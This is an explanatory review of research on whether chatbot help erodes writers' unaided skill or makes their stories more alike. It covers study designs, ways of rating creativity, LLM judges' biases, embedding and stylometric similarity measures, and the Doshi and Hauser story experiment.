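# Do chatbots erode or homogenise people's creative writing? The evidence

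## What would it mean for a chatbot to erode or homogenise someone's writing?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on very large collections of writing and generate text by predicting likely continuations. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, students, hobbyists and professional authors have used them for stories, poems and scripts as well as essays and emails. Psychologists, education researchers and computer scientists have two main worries about this. One is erosion, meaning that people who rely on a chatbot become worse at writing without it. The other is homogenisation, meaning that different people's texts become more alike in their ideas, structure or wording.

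It is hard to measure how much fiction people write with chatbots, because the companies keep most of the logs private. WildChat is a public set of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that more than a third of them contained fiction, including original stories, scripts, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. People who agree to publish their chats are probably not typical, so the figure is better evidence that the practice is common than of its exact share.

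A chatbot can offer a writer ideas, draft passages, revise the writer's own drafts, or comment on a draft and leave the changes to the writer. Participants in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) described most of these uses. One asked for feedback on outlines because it started the brainstorming. Another asked for rewrites of sentences that felt "weird or tedious". Someone preparing for a job interview asked ChatGPT for a sample science fiction micro-story, while a novelist with a recently published book used it mostly for fact checking, spelling and grammar. These uses leave different amounts of the work to the writer. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) separates help with ideas, help with wording and help with both, and notes that heavier help can make writing easier while weakening the writer's sense that the text is their own.

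### Writing with help and writing alone

Assisted performance is the quality of what a person produces with help. Unaided ability is the quality of what they can produce without it, and researchers have to test it separately. Learning researchers made this distinction long before chatbots, and *The generative paradox* (2026) credits it to a 2015 review by Soderstrom and Bjork. It matters more with chatbots because they can do so much of the thinking that the text improves whether or not the person's ability does. When a pupil's essay improves under a teacher's guidance, the pupil has usually understood something new. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes in detail how chatbots weaken this link between performance and ability.

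*AI-mediated writing and durable learning* (Lan and Niu, 2026) gives the example of an English learner's sentence, "online classes make students convenient because they can study at home", which a chatbot revises so that "convenient" describes the classes. One learner notices this change and uses the adjective correctly the following week, while another pastes in the new sentence and moves on. Their revised drafts are identical, so nobody can tell from the drafts which of them learned anything.

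An example with invented numbers shows what a later test can reveal. Suppose a student, Mira, writes a short story alone in September, and the markers give it 50 out of 100. She spends the term writing with a chatbot, and a story she writes with its help scores 65. In December she writes another story alone. A control group that also averaged 50 in September spends the term writing without AI and takes the same December test.

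If Mira scores 50 and the controls also average 50, she has made no lasting gain, but she has lost nothing. Her fifteen extra points depended on the chatbot. Karny and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). People did better with the AI, and afterwards showed neither a drop in skill nor any carry-over, meaning an effect that outlasts the help.

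If Mira scores 52 and the controls reach 56, she has improved, but less than she would have with a term of ordinary practice. This shortfall is foregone learning. The best-known case comes from school mathematics, where students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later test without it than students who had never had one. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, interpret that result as a failure to acquire a skill.

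If Mira scores 46 while the controls stay at 50, her ability has fallen below its earlier level, which is erosion. If the controls had also dropped to 46, the most likely explanation would be a harder test in December. Cash and colleagues give a medical example, in which endoscopists' detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. That study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so other changes over those months could explain some or all of the fall.

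If Mira scores 60 and the controls reach 56, she has learned more with the chatbot than she would have learned without it.

People often confuse foregone learning with erosion, and a weak study design makes this easy to do. In both of Mira's bad outcomes she finishes four points behind the controls, 52 against 56 in one and 46 against 50 in the other. A researcher who tests everyone only in December sees the same gap in both cases, and needs a September score to tell whether Mira improved slowly or got worse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains that doctors call losing a skill deskilling, failing to develop it never-skilling, and learning a distorted version from faulty AI output mis-skilling. In writing, mis-skilling might mean that a student picks up a chatbot's stock phrases and takes them for good style.

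Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, use "erosion" to mean a fall in students' confidence in their own creative writing. Students' confidence and the quality of their stories can change independently, even in opposite directions.

### Becoming alike and losing a voice

Homogenisation is a property of a group of texts, not of a single story. Suppose Mira's class of twenty writes stories about a lost key. Without help, the students write about a burglary, a ghost and two divorces, and many of the other stories do not quite work. With a chatbot, every student's mark goes up, but in fourteen of the twenty stories the key opens a dead grandmother's box of letters. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) defines homogenisation as a reduced diversity of meanings across users, which can occur even while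 individual creativity improves.

A writer's voice consists of the habits of wording, viewpoint and subject that make their texts recognisable, so its erosion is judged against the writer's own earlier work. In an example from *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026), a Chinese student writing in a second language opens an essay on smoking bans by putting the question directly to the reader, then writes "I hate" and "I think". GPT-4o's revision turns the question into an impersonal noun phrase in the third person. Many examiners would mark the revision higher. Whether the student has lost something depends on what the writing is for.

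Chatbots can homogenise content and style independently. A class might take the same plot from a chatbot and tell it in twenty distinct voices. Conversely, a study of more than 880,000 texts, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises, found that LLMs were making writing styles more similar while leaving the overall meaning unchanged.

A chatbot can push everyone's style in the same direction without making their writing more alike. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined three models that rewrote personal narratives. All three shifted all 13 stylistic markers in the same direction. When the prompt told them to preserve the author's voice, the shifts were weaker but mostly still in that direction. Suppose three writers use 4, 7 and 10 contractions per hundred words. If revision removes three from each, they are left with 1, 4 and 7, so all of them have moved away from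 their own habits but are as far apart as before. If revision instead brings all of them down to 1, they have lost their voices and become alike. Evidence of a shared direction therefore supports a claim about voice more directly than a claim about homogenisation, which needs a measure of the distance between texts.

### Why researchers expect different things

People who expect chatbots to harm skill mostly base this on cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to an outside tool. People acquire and keep skills by practising them, so a tool that takes over the practice should slow a beginner's learning and let an experienced person's skill decline. Cash and colleagues expect both effects when someone hands over the relevant work entirely. They expect the harm to be limited to that skill, because decades of research on brain training suggest that general capacities such as working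 memory are very hard to change in either direction.

Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, extend the argument to creativity. They suggest that people who receive ready-made ideas get less practice at finding their own and at sitting through the uncomfortable stage before an idea arrives. These people may also credit their successes to the machine, and may lose the judgement that comes from producing many ideas and discarding most of them. Gupta and Shabista predict that over two years, unaided divergent thinking (producing many different ideas from one prompt) will fall more in heavy users than in light users. Their paper contains no new data. It argues from earlier technologies, and the evidence on those is mixed. They report that a large 1986 meta-analysis found no significant harm from calculators to computational skills where teachers had integrated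 them thoughtfully.

The effect of a chatbot on someone's writing depends largely on which part of the work they delegate. Lan and Niu use the term "cognitive bypassing" for delegating the operation a person is supposed to be learning, without seriously attempting or evaluating it. A fiction student who asks for a synonym would lose little practice, because they still have to judge whether the word fits. Asking for a whole paragraph removes the need for such judgments, and asking for the plot would remove the practice in plotting. On this view, "using AI" is too broad a category to predict the effect on someone's writing, and an average over all users may hide opposite effects.

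Researchers who study how people generate ideas worry about a different problem, anchoring, in which the first idea narrows the ones that follow. Psychologists called this fixation long before LLMs. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reviews research which found that designers who see a sample product with serious flaws tend to build the same flaws into their own designs. People who see examples before brainstorming often produce as many ideas as anyone else, but the ideas conform more. Telling them not to copy the examples does not help. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes part of this to unconscious borrowing, and points out that a model's own list can narrow in a similar way, since the model predicts each item from text that includes the earlier ones.

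Anchoring implies that people's writing will become more alike, but not that they will lose skill. A writer who has seen one chatbot suggestion may write a narrower story that afternoon and still be able to write a different one a month later. The effect on a group could still be large, because so many people consult the same few models. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports an interview in which de Rooij and Biskjaer compare their findings to classic fixation, amplified by so many people using AI at the same time.

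Some researchers expect chatbots to make people better writers. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, accept that AI reduces effort and that less effort, other things being equal, means less learning. But they argue that AI can also improve teaching, because abstract advice such as "less is more" is hard to apply until one has seen it applied, and a chatbot can show learners a good version of their own text within seconds. Skill then depends on whether the better teaching outweighs the lost effort. When Lira and colleagues described one of their experiments to 150 outsiders, 64.7% ranked practising alone above practising with the AI tool. The experiments found the opposite, but they tested only cover letters.

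Cover letters are well suited to learning by imitation, because people largely agree on what a good one looks like. Du and Yu argue that a novice can learn academic writing by imitation without losing much of their voice, since expressing a voice is not the purpose of academic writing, whereas in literary writing the author's particular way of seeing is part of the product. So imitating a chatbot may teach a young novelist useful things about dialogue or pacing while also making their style more like the chatbot's. If a whole class studies the same AI-written examples, imitating them could make the students' writing both better and more alike.

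### Stories, essays and lists of uses for a brick

Some of the evidence comes from randomised experiments, which compare people with and without AI help and, in a few cases, test them again after the help is removed. Surveys record writers' habits and feelings, and panel studies repeat the same questions with the same people several times. Large text collections allow comparisons of writing from before and after ChatGPT's release. Each kind of evidence has limits. If a survey finds that heavy users are weaker writers, the chatbot may have weakened them, or struggling writers may have been more drawn to it. A text collection can show that essays have become more alike, but it won't include supervised writing done without AI help unless someone arranged for that.

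The writing task matters at least as much. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, describe the standard idea-listing tests. The alternate uses task asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a brick. The consequences task asks what would happen if, for example, people could fly. The divergent association task asks for unrelated words. These tests are quick, and researchers can score thousands of answers automatically. They measure how people come up with ideas but leave out nearly everything a writer does next, such as choosing one idea, staying with it, finding a narrator and cutting. Other studies ask for ideas under constraints, such as new products or ways to improve public transport, where there are fewer sensible answers to begin with.

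Results from one of these tasks often don't hold for another. In the meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, which covers studies up to May 2025, the AI systems of the time did much better than people at alternate uses tasks and much worse at creative writing. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenisation in constrained idea tasks than in open-ended ones. A finding about listing uses for a brick is therefore weak evidence about novels. Findings about essays have a further problem, because students are supposed to follow a shared conventional form.

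Creative writing accounts for 48 of the 127 effect sizes that Holzner and colleagues collected. But 100 of the 127 compare a machine's work with a person's, which is not evidence about erosion or homogenisation. Another 21 compare people working with AI to people working alone, and only six, from four studies, measure diversity. Two of those four studies used stories, and the others used research proposals and business ideas. The stories are often very short. A typical task, from *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), is to write three to five sentences containing the words "stamp", "letter" and "send".

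## How are creativity and sameness in writing measured?

A story has no correct answer, so researchers usually ask several readers to rate it and average their ratings. Most researchers define a creative text as one that is both new and good at what it is for. Yang, Xin and colleagues (2026) call these qualities originality and effectiveness in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, and they ask raters to score each on a separate scale. A text can score high on one and low on the other, as highly original nonsense would.

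Product ideas are judged on how practical they are, a standard that needs some adjusting to fit fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults, and 600 other people to rate them. Their novelty score combines ratings of how novel, original and rare a story seemed. Their usefulness score combines ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do so. An excellent short piece that nobody could extend would lose points, so "usefulness" in this study is close to commercial promise.

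### Readers as judges

Researchers try to hide each text's origin from raters, because people judge a text differently when they think a machine wrote it. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed 556 people passages by the French novelist Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them, with no labels, true labels or false ones. The labels shifted judgments by 13.7 percentage points in favour of whatever people took to be human. Doshi and Hauser's raters scored their six stories before hearing anything about AI.

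The best-known rating procedure is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. People who know the field independently rate the works relative to one another, using their own sense of what is creative rather than a set definition. If their ratings agree closely, researchers use the average as the measure of creativity.

Researchers usually report agreement as an intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means that the raters' scores match perfectly and values near 0 mean almost no agreement. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had two blind raters for each task score ideas from 61 students, and report ICCs of at least 0.90. Raters find it harder to agree on whole texts. Yang and colleagues gave five raters a detailed rubric, had them all score the same 15% of the texts, and then had them discuss their disagreements. After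 this training, the ICCs for originality still ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, with a mean of 0.79.

Those ICCs are for the average of five raters' scores, which is much more reliable than any one rater's score. By the standard formula, an ICC of 0.79 for the average implies an agreement of only about 0.43 between two individual raters. A study that relies on one or two readers per story therefore has a noisy measure, even if the readers are careful.

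Creativity may also be the quality readers agree on least. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored the same 30 Korean essays and agreed more on the total score than on either of the two creativity criteria. All three still gave the student essays a lower average total than any LLM's essays.

The choice of readers can reverse a result. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, showed pairs of short passages to 28 writers, nearly all from American creative writing programmes, and to 131 college-educated members of the public. In each pair, a human and an LLM had imitated the same well-known author. When the LLMs worked only from a prompt with examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the public preferred the AI one. The public mostly praised flow and clarity, while the writers paid more attention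 to narrative voice, imagery and syntax. But after Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained a model further on each author's complete books, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar split in five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They trained a small model for each reader to predict that person's preferences from 17 measurable features of the texts. One group of readers, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional movement of the story. So a claim that AI help makes stories better is incomplete unless it specifies who read them.

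### Do short tests of creativity predict good stories?

Rating stories is slow, so many researchers use short tests instead. One is the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for an object. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025) gave people two minutes per object. Their example of a good answer is using a pair of trousers as a makeshift flag. They scored the originality of each idea, the number of ideas, how much a person's ideas differed from one another, and how far later ideas departed from earlier ones.

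The way researchers combine such scores affects what they measure. Liu and colleagues added up the novelty ratings of all of a person's ideas, so ten ideas rated 2 earn 20 points and three ideas rated 5 earn 15. The total therefore partly measures quantity. Liu and colleagues also asked people to pick their own most creative idea, and compared its rating with that of their best-rated idea. This is closer to what a writer does, since writers discard most of a story's possible plots.

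In the remote associates test, people see three words and try to find a fourth that connects them. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". Psychologists use the test to measure convergent thinking, or finding the one solution that fits. In the divergent association task, people list ten unrelated words, and software scores the list by how far apart the words' meanings are.

Some direct evidence supports the divergent association task. Doshi and Hauser gave it to their writers before the story task. Among those who then wrote without AI, readers rated the higher scorers' stories as more novel and more useful. Ratings for high and low scorers differed by roughly a tenth. Doshi and Hauser describe the score as a measure of a writer's inherent creativity, but ten words are limited evidence for that. A large vocabulary could help with both tasks, and an eight-sentence story leaves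 little room for the planning that a longer one needs.

The evidence for the alternate uses task is weaker. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers often assume a link between divergent-thinking tests and creativity, but nobody has proved it for people or for AI. Holzner and colleagues found that AI systems can do well at alternate uses and badly at creative writing, though the two abilities could still be correlated in people. But neither Kumar and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues asked their participants to write stories, so their experiments can't show whether people who became worse at thinking up uses for a tyre also became worse at writing fiction.

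The remote associates test seems the least likely of these to predict a good story, because each question has one right answer, while a writer chooses among many acceptable ones. It also depends on knowing the language well. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, people who had first listed more words beginning with a given letter tended to be more accurate on the test.

### Can software replace the readers?

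Software is fairly good at scoring the originality of short answers to a fixed question. Kumar and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had trained on people's ratings of alternate uses for objects. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, and Kumar and colleagues used only the five objects on which it did best.

Stories are harder to judge. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of stories that people had written in response to prompts on a Reddit forum, and counted the one with more upvotes as better. On 2,480 test pairs, where guessing would score 50%, the best general-purpose chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on other pairs from the forum reached 78%. Upvotes measure popularity and reflect readers' biases. Before Fein and colleagues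 corrected for length, the longer story won in 65% of pairs, and a model trained without the correction had a strong bias towards longer stories.

LLMs are worse at matching human judgments of writing when those judgments come mainly from experts. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five datasets into 4,729 judgments of writing quality, most of them by experts. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did little better than guessing, and did especially badly on pairs with one human and one AI text. In one example, an LLM rated its own paragraph above one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a model on AI paragraphs that professional writers had edited, treating each edited version as better than the original. This model reached 74% accuracy.

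Tutone and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge favours AI stories. They took 100 stories from the same Reddit forum and generated another 100 with five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and an LLM judge, Llama 3.3, then rated all 200 from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without being told which were AI-generated. The table gives some of the average ratings.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | LLM judge: human stories | LLM judge: AI stories |
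|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers found a clear difference between the human and AI stories on only two of the eleven qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and they favoured the AI stories on both. The LLM judge favoured the AI stories on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Its rankings of the human stories also matched readers' rankings poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

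Some of this disagreement probably comes from the human ratings. Each story had only 2.21 readers on average, so even a perfect judge could not have matched their scores closely. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and those who chose to read in Italian read the human stories in Gemini's translation. They were partly rating a model's prose whether a story was by a human or an AI, which may have hidden a real difference. Neither problem explains why the judge gave every AI story full marks.

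There is also evidence against LLM judges having a general bias towards AI prose. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge scored human film plots at 2.69 out of 5 and LLM-written plots at 2.02. The human plots came from real films, a stronger set than a random sample of forum stories, and the judge was prompted to assess specific things such as logic and plot development. But when the same judge was run three times on the same text, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings closely matched those of two human raters, and GPT-4o's matched them less well.

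Results for essay scoring are similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which LLM scores agreed moderately or well with human scores. In one study, a trained model gave exactly the same score as humans 78.3% of the time but tended to overrate weak essays. Another found that LLM scorers favoured GPT-generated text.

Labels can reverse the bias. When Haverals ran the labelling experiment on 13 AI models, the labels shifted the models' judgments by 34.3 percentage points in favour of text labelled as human-written, two and a half times the effect on people. So it is even more important to hide a text's origin from an LLM judge than from a human reader.

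Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may judge better. Until someone shows that they do, using an LLM as a judge is a risky way to study how chatbots affect writing. If a student picks up a chatbot's smooth, detailed style and then writes a story alone, a judge that favours this style would record an improvement in unaided ability. An expert reader might mainly notice that the student had lost their own voice.

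Simpler software counts unusual wording. The Creativity Index, for example, measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that do not appear in a huge collection of web pages. In Tutone and colleagues' study, its correlation with readers' creativity ratings was 0.07. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) helps to explain this weak correlation. Expert writers made 8,618 annotations of human and AI text, and they judged only about 9% of the expressions in the quarter with the rarest wording to be creative. LLM judges' novelty ratings tracked the preferences of expert writers more closely than the word-sequence counts did.

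### Putting a number on sameness

High scores for individual texts can hide homogenisation. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the divergent association task in which LLMs scored above the average person, although the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of their word lists. Researchers have to compare texts with one another to detect this kind of sameness.

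They usually do this by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One can picture the list as an arrow, with texts of similar meaning pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings A and B measures how closely their directions match:

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B is the result of multiplying each number in A by the number in the same position in B and adding up the products. ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

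Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three students write stories without help, and the embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each has length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is always 1. The first and second stories have a similarity of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The first and third have 0.6, and the second and third have 0.8. The mean of the three pairs is 0.47. Three other students write with a chatbot, and the embeddings are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). These pairs have similarities of 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.79, so the assisted stories are more alike.

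Doshi and Hauser instead compared each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. For the same six invented stories, their method gives 0.58 for the unaided group and 0.84 for the assisted one. The assisted stories still score as more alike, but both scores are higher and the gap between them is 0.25 instead of 0.32. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of homogenisation for the same texts.

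### What distorts a similarity score

**Shared topic.** Stories about the same thing have similar embeddings whoever writes them. In the example, adding a third number, 1, to every story could represent a shared topic, so that (1, 0) becomes (1, 0, 1). The mean similarity then rises from 0.47 to 0.73 in the unaided group and from 0.79 to 0.89 in the assisted one. The differences between the stories are unchanged, but the gap in mean similarity between the groups has halved.

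The same happens in real data. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar stories written without AI help were to AI-generated ideas on the same topic, which the writers had never seen. The average similarity was 82.85 out of 100. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the mean similarity in the group without ChatGPT ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 over the days when the other group was using it. The tasks changed from day to day, which may fully explain the variation. Comparing two groups, or two school years, is only fair if both wrote on the same prompts.

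**The embedding model.** Similarity scores should only be compared with others from the same embedding model, because different models give different typical scores, and some give almost any two English texts a high one. On the first day of Liu and colleagues' experiment, before anyone used ChatGPT, the mean similarity was about 0.36. Doshi and Hauser's score of 82.85 doesn't show that their writers were more than twice as alike, because the two studies used different texts and different embedding models.

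For this reason, Doshi and Hauser also report how widely the scores varied. Scores for stories written without AI spanned only 8.10 points on the 100-point scale, so a difference of 0.87 points, though small on the full scale, is about a tenth of the range. But the range depends only on the two most extreme stories, so the standard deviation would be a steadier measure.

**Text length.** Many embedding models in effect average over the words of a text, so differences can cancel out in a long text. Suppose one story has scenes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has scenes at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The averages, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), point in the same direction, so the similarity of the two stories is 1, even though no scene in one matches a scene in the other and the mean similarity between their scenes is 0.7. Some models also cut long texts short. By default, the popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2,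 which Patel and colleagues used, reads only about the first 200 words, so it would compare only the openings of longer stories.

Length is a particular problem in research on chatbots, because AI help can change how long people's texts are. LLMs also tend to write texts of nearly the same length, so Tutone and colleagues had to instruct theirs to vary it.

Studies differ in whether they compare whole lists or single ideas. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses for an object as one text. Kumar and colleagues embedded each idea separately, drew seven ideas at random from different people, took the median distance between them, and repeated this 150 times. If everyone in a group lists the same clever use alongside six different ones, the first method may barely detect the overlap. To test whether people reused earlier ideas, Kumar and colleagues measured each new idea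 against its closest match instead of taking the average, since a person usually borrows from one idea at a time.

The names of sentence-level scores can also be misleading. Tutone and colleagues' "diversity" score compares the sentences within one story, so twenty similar stories could all score high. A program that looks for shared phrases would miss the similarity between two stories with the same plot in different wording, but an embedding would probably place them close together.

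### Counting a writer's habits

Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, so they are a poor measure of voice. The usual alternative is stylometry, which involves counting habitual features such as sentence length, punctuation and common words. Scholars have long used it to settle disputes about authorship. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the disputed *Federalist Papers*, relying on small words such as "upon", which Alexander Hamilton used far more often than James Madison. Small words are good evidence because writers need them for any subject and rarely think about them.

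A standard method, Burrows's Delta, expresses each count as a number of standard deviations above or below the average writer, then averages the differences between two texts. It normally uses the most common words, but the arithmetic works for other features too. The table shows invented numbers for Mira, the student from the earlier example.

| Feature | Class average (standard deviation) | Mira's earlier stories | New story, written alone | New story after AI revision |
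|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions per 100 words | 4 (2) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Words per sentence | 16 (4) | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| "I", "me" or "my" per 100 words | 3 (2) | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Mira's earlier stories are one standard deviation from the class average on every feature. Her new story is half a standard deviation from the average, in the same directions, so its distance from her earlier work is 0.5. After the revision, the story is half a standard deviation on the other side of the average, and the distance is 1.5. The 1.5 would be hard to interpret without the 0.5, because everyone's style varies somewhat from one story to the next.

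The choice of features should depend on the question. Yang and colleagues started with more than 50 features of Chinese texts and kept the 15 that correlated with raters' scores for originality or effectiveness. This is sensible for explaining the ratings, but it would be a mistake for measuring a writer's voice, because it discards habits that readers neither reward nor punish, and those may be the most personal ones.

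Stylometry also needs plenty of text. In a 100-word story, one extra contraction raises the rate by one per hundred words, which is half a standard deviation in Mira's class. Many experiments on chatbots use stories about that long. Counting captures little of a writer's viewpoint or choice of subject, so researchers still need readers to judge those. Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed their judges an original passage by an author and two imitations, and asked which imitation was closer in style. Researchers could run the same test on a student, using the student's earlier stories as the original.

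## What happens to stories while the writer has AI help?

In the best-known experiments on chatbots and fiction, some people write with AI help, others write without it, and readers rate all the stories. Readers usually rate the assisted stories a little higher, or at least no lower, but those stories are also more alike, as measured by similarity scores. The researchers did not ask the writers for another story without AI afterwards, so the experiments cannot show whether AI help changed anyone's unaided ability.

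### Eight sentences and an idea from GPT-4

Doshi and Hauser recruited their 293 writers from the UK public through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each writer received one of three topics at random: an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet. Ninety-five people wrote without AI. Another 100 could press a button for one story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and 98 could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary of a story on the writer's topic. Writers could not paste the ideas into their own text, change the prompt or reply to the model, so they had help with ideas but wrote the sentences themselves.

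Most people who had the button for AI ideas (88.4%) used it. Those who could request up to five ideas took 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser's analysis included the people who never pressed the button. Dropping them would have meant comparing self-selected AI users with a random group of non-users.

The 600 readers then scored the stories from 1 to 9. Most stories had 11 to 13 readers, far more than in most studies of this kind. The table gives the average score for each group of writers.

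| | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness | 5.02 | 5.21 | 5.48 |
| Well written | 4.68 | 4.80 | 5.05 |
| Enjoyable | 4.51 | 4.73 | 4.89 |
| Surprising twist | 3.41 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Funny | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.98 |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | 89.96 | 90.83 | 90.68 |

Getting one idea from the AI raised stories' novelty by 5.4% and usefulness by 3.7%, and getting up to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. The small drop in funniness could be due to chance. The gains are real but modest, at most half a point on a nine-point scale. Individual readers' scores varied so much between stories and between readers that which group the writer was in explained less than 1% of the variation.

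AI ideas seem to have helped mainly by lifting weak stories. The lowest-rated story without AI, in which the narrator rows out to sea in a coat, hat and gloves, reaches an island and starts to fish, scored 1.54 for novelty. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI ideas pushed the best stories beyond what creative people write alone. The most novel story without AI, in which gulls attack a girl who has taken her father's boat out alone, scored 6.11. The most novel story by someone with one AI idea, about divers on Venus who hate each other, scored 6.19.

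Before writing, everyone took the divergent association task, a ten-word test of creativity. AI ideas helped the low scorers but made almost no difference for high scorers. Among low scorers, access to up to five ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%. Readers also rated these stories up to 26.6% better written and up to 22.6% more enjoyable.

In Doshi and Hauser's regression, writers without AI who scored ten points higher on the word test wrote stories that scored about 0.38 points higher for novelty and 0.45 higher for usefulness. Among writers who could get five ideas from the AI, a ten-point higher score went with only about 0.10 more points for novelty and no more for usefulness. Doshi and Hauser call this an equalising effect, which is accurate for the stories but doesn't mean that the low scorers had become more inventive. A teacher who saw only the assisted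 stories could no longer tell who the inventive writers were.

Writers with access to AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than writers without access rated theirs. Readers who learned that a writer had access to AI ideas rated the writer's ownership of the story 25.4% lower if the writer had access to one idea and 31.0% lower if the writer had access to up to five.

The experiment had no group of writers who received ideas from another person. Story prompts by a human author might have helped the weaker writers just as much, so the gain may come from having any starting point. That would matter little to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but it limits what we can conclude from the result about AI specifically.

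### What the figure of 10.7% means

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, access to one AI idea raised the average similarity of stories by 0.87 points, from about 90 on a scale where 100 means identical embeddings. That is an increase of about 1%. The experiment's best-known figure, 10.7%, is the same rise as a share of the range of scores, and is easy to misread as meaning that the stories were 10.7% more alike.

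The 10.7% figure is the 0.87-point rise divided by 8.10, the range of scores among the stories written without AI. For writers with up to five ideas, the rise was 0.72 points, or 8.9% of that range. The paper also gives 10.7% as the novelty gain of low scorers with up to five ideas, but the match is a coincidence.

The 1% figure understates the rise, because nearly every story scored close to 90. Comparing the rise with the standard deviation is fairer. Doshi and Hauser report a standard error of 0.161 for the 95 stories written without AI, and multiplying that by the square root of 95 gives a standard deviation of about 1.6. The rise is then about 0.55 standard deviations with one idea and 0.46 with up to five. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average story from the one-idea group was more typical than about 71% of the stories written without AI, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

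Similarity was slightly lower when writers could get up to five AI ideas rather than one, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Stories also moved towards the ideas their writers had seen. Stories by people who used an AI idea had an average similarity of 87.59 to that idea. Stories written without AI averaged 82.85 against ideas their writers had never seen, and those by the 23 people who had the AI button but never pressed it averaged 82.89. This suggests that the ideas themselves caused the convergence, though explaining why people stay so close to them needs separate evidence.

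Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use AI ideas, because readers rate the resulting stories higher, but if everyone does so, readers get a narrower choice of stories. The argument depends on many writers using similar models in similar ways. In this experiment, the AI ideas all came from the same model and nearly identical prompts, and writers couldn't ask for something stranger, as real users can, though many may not.

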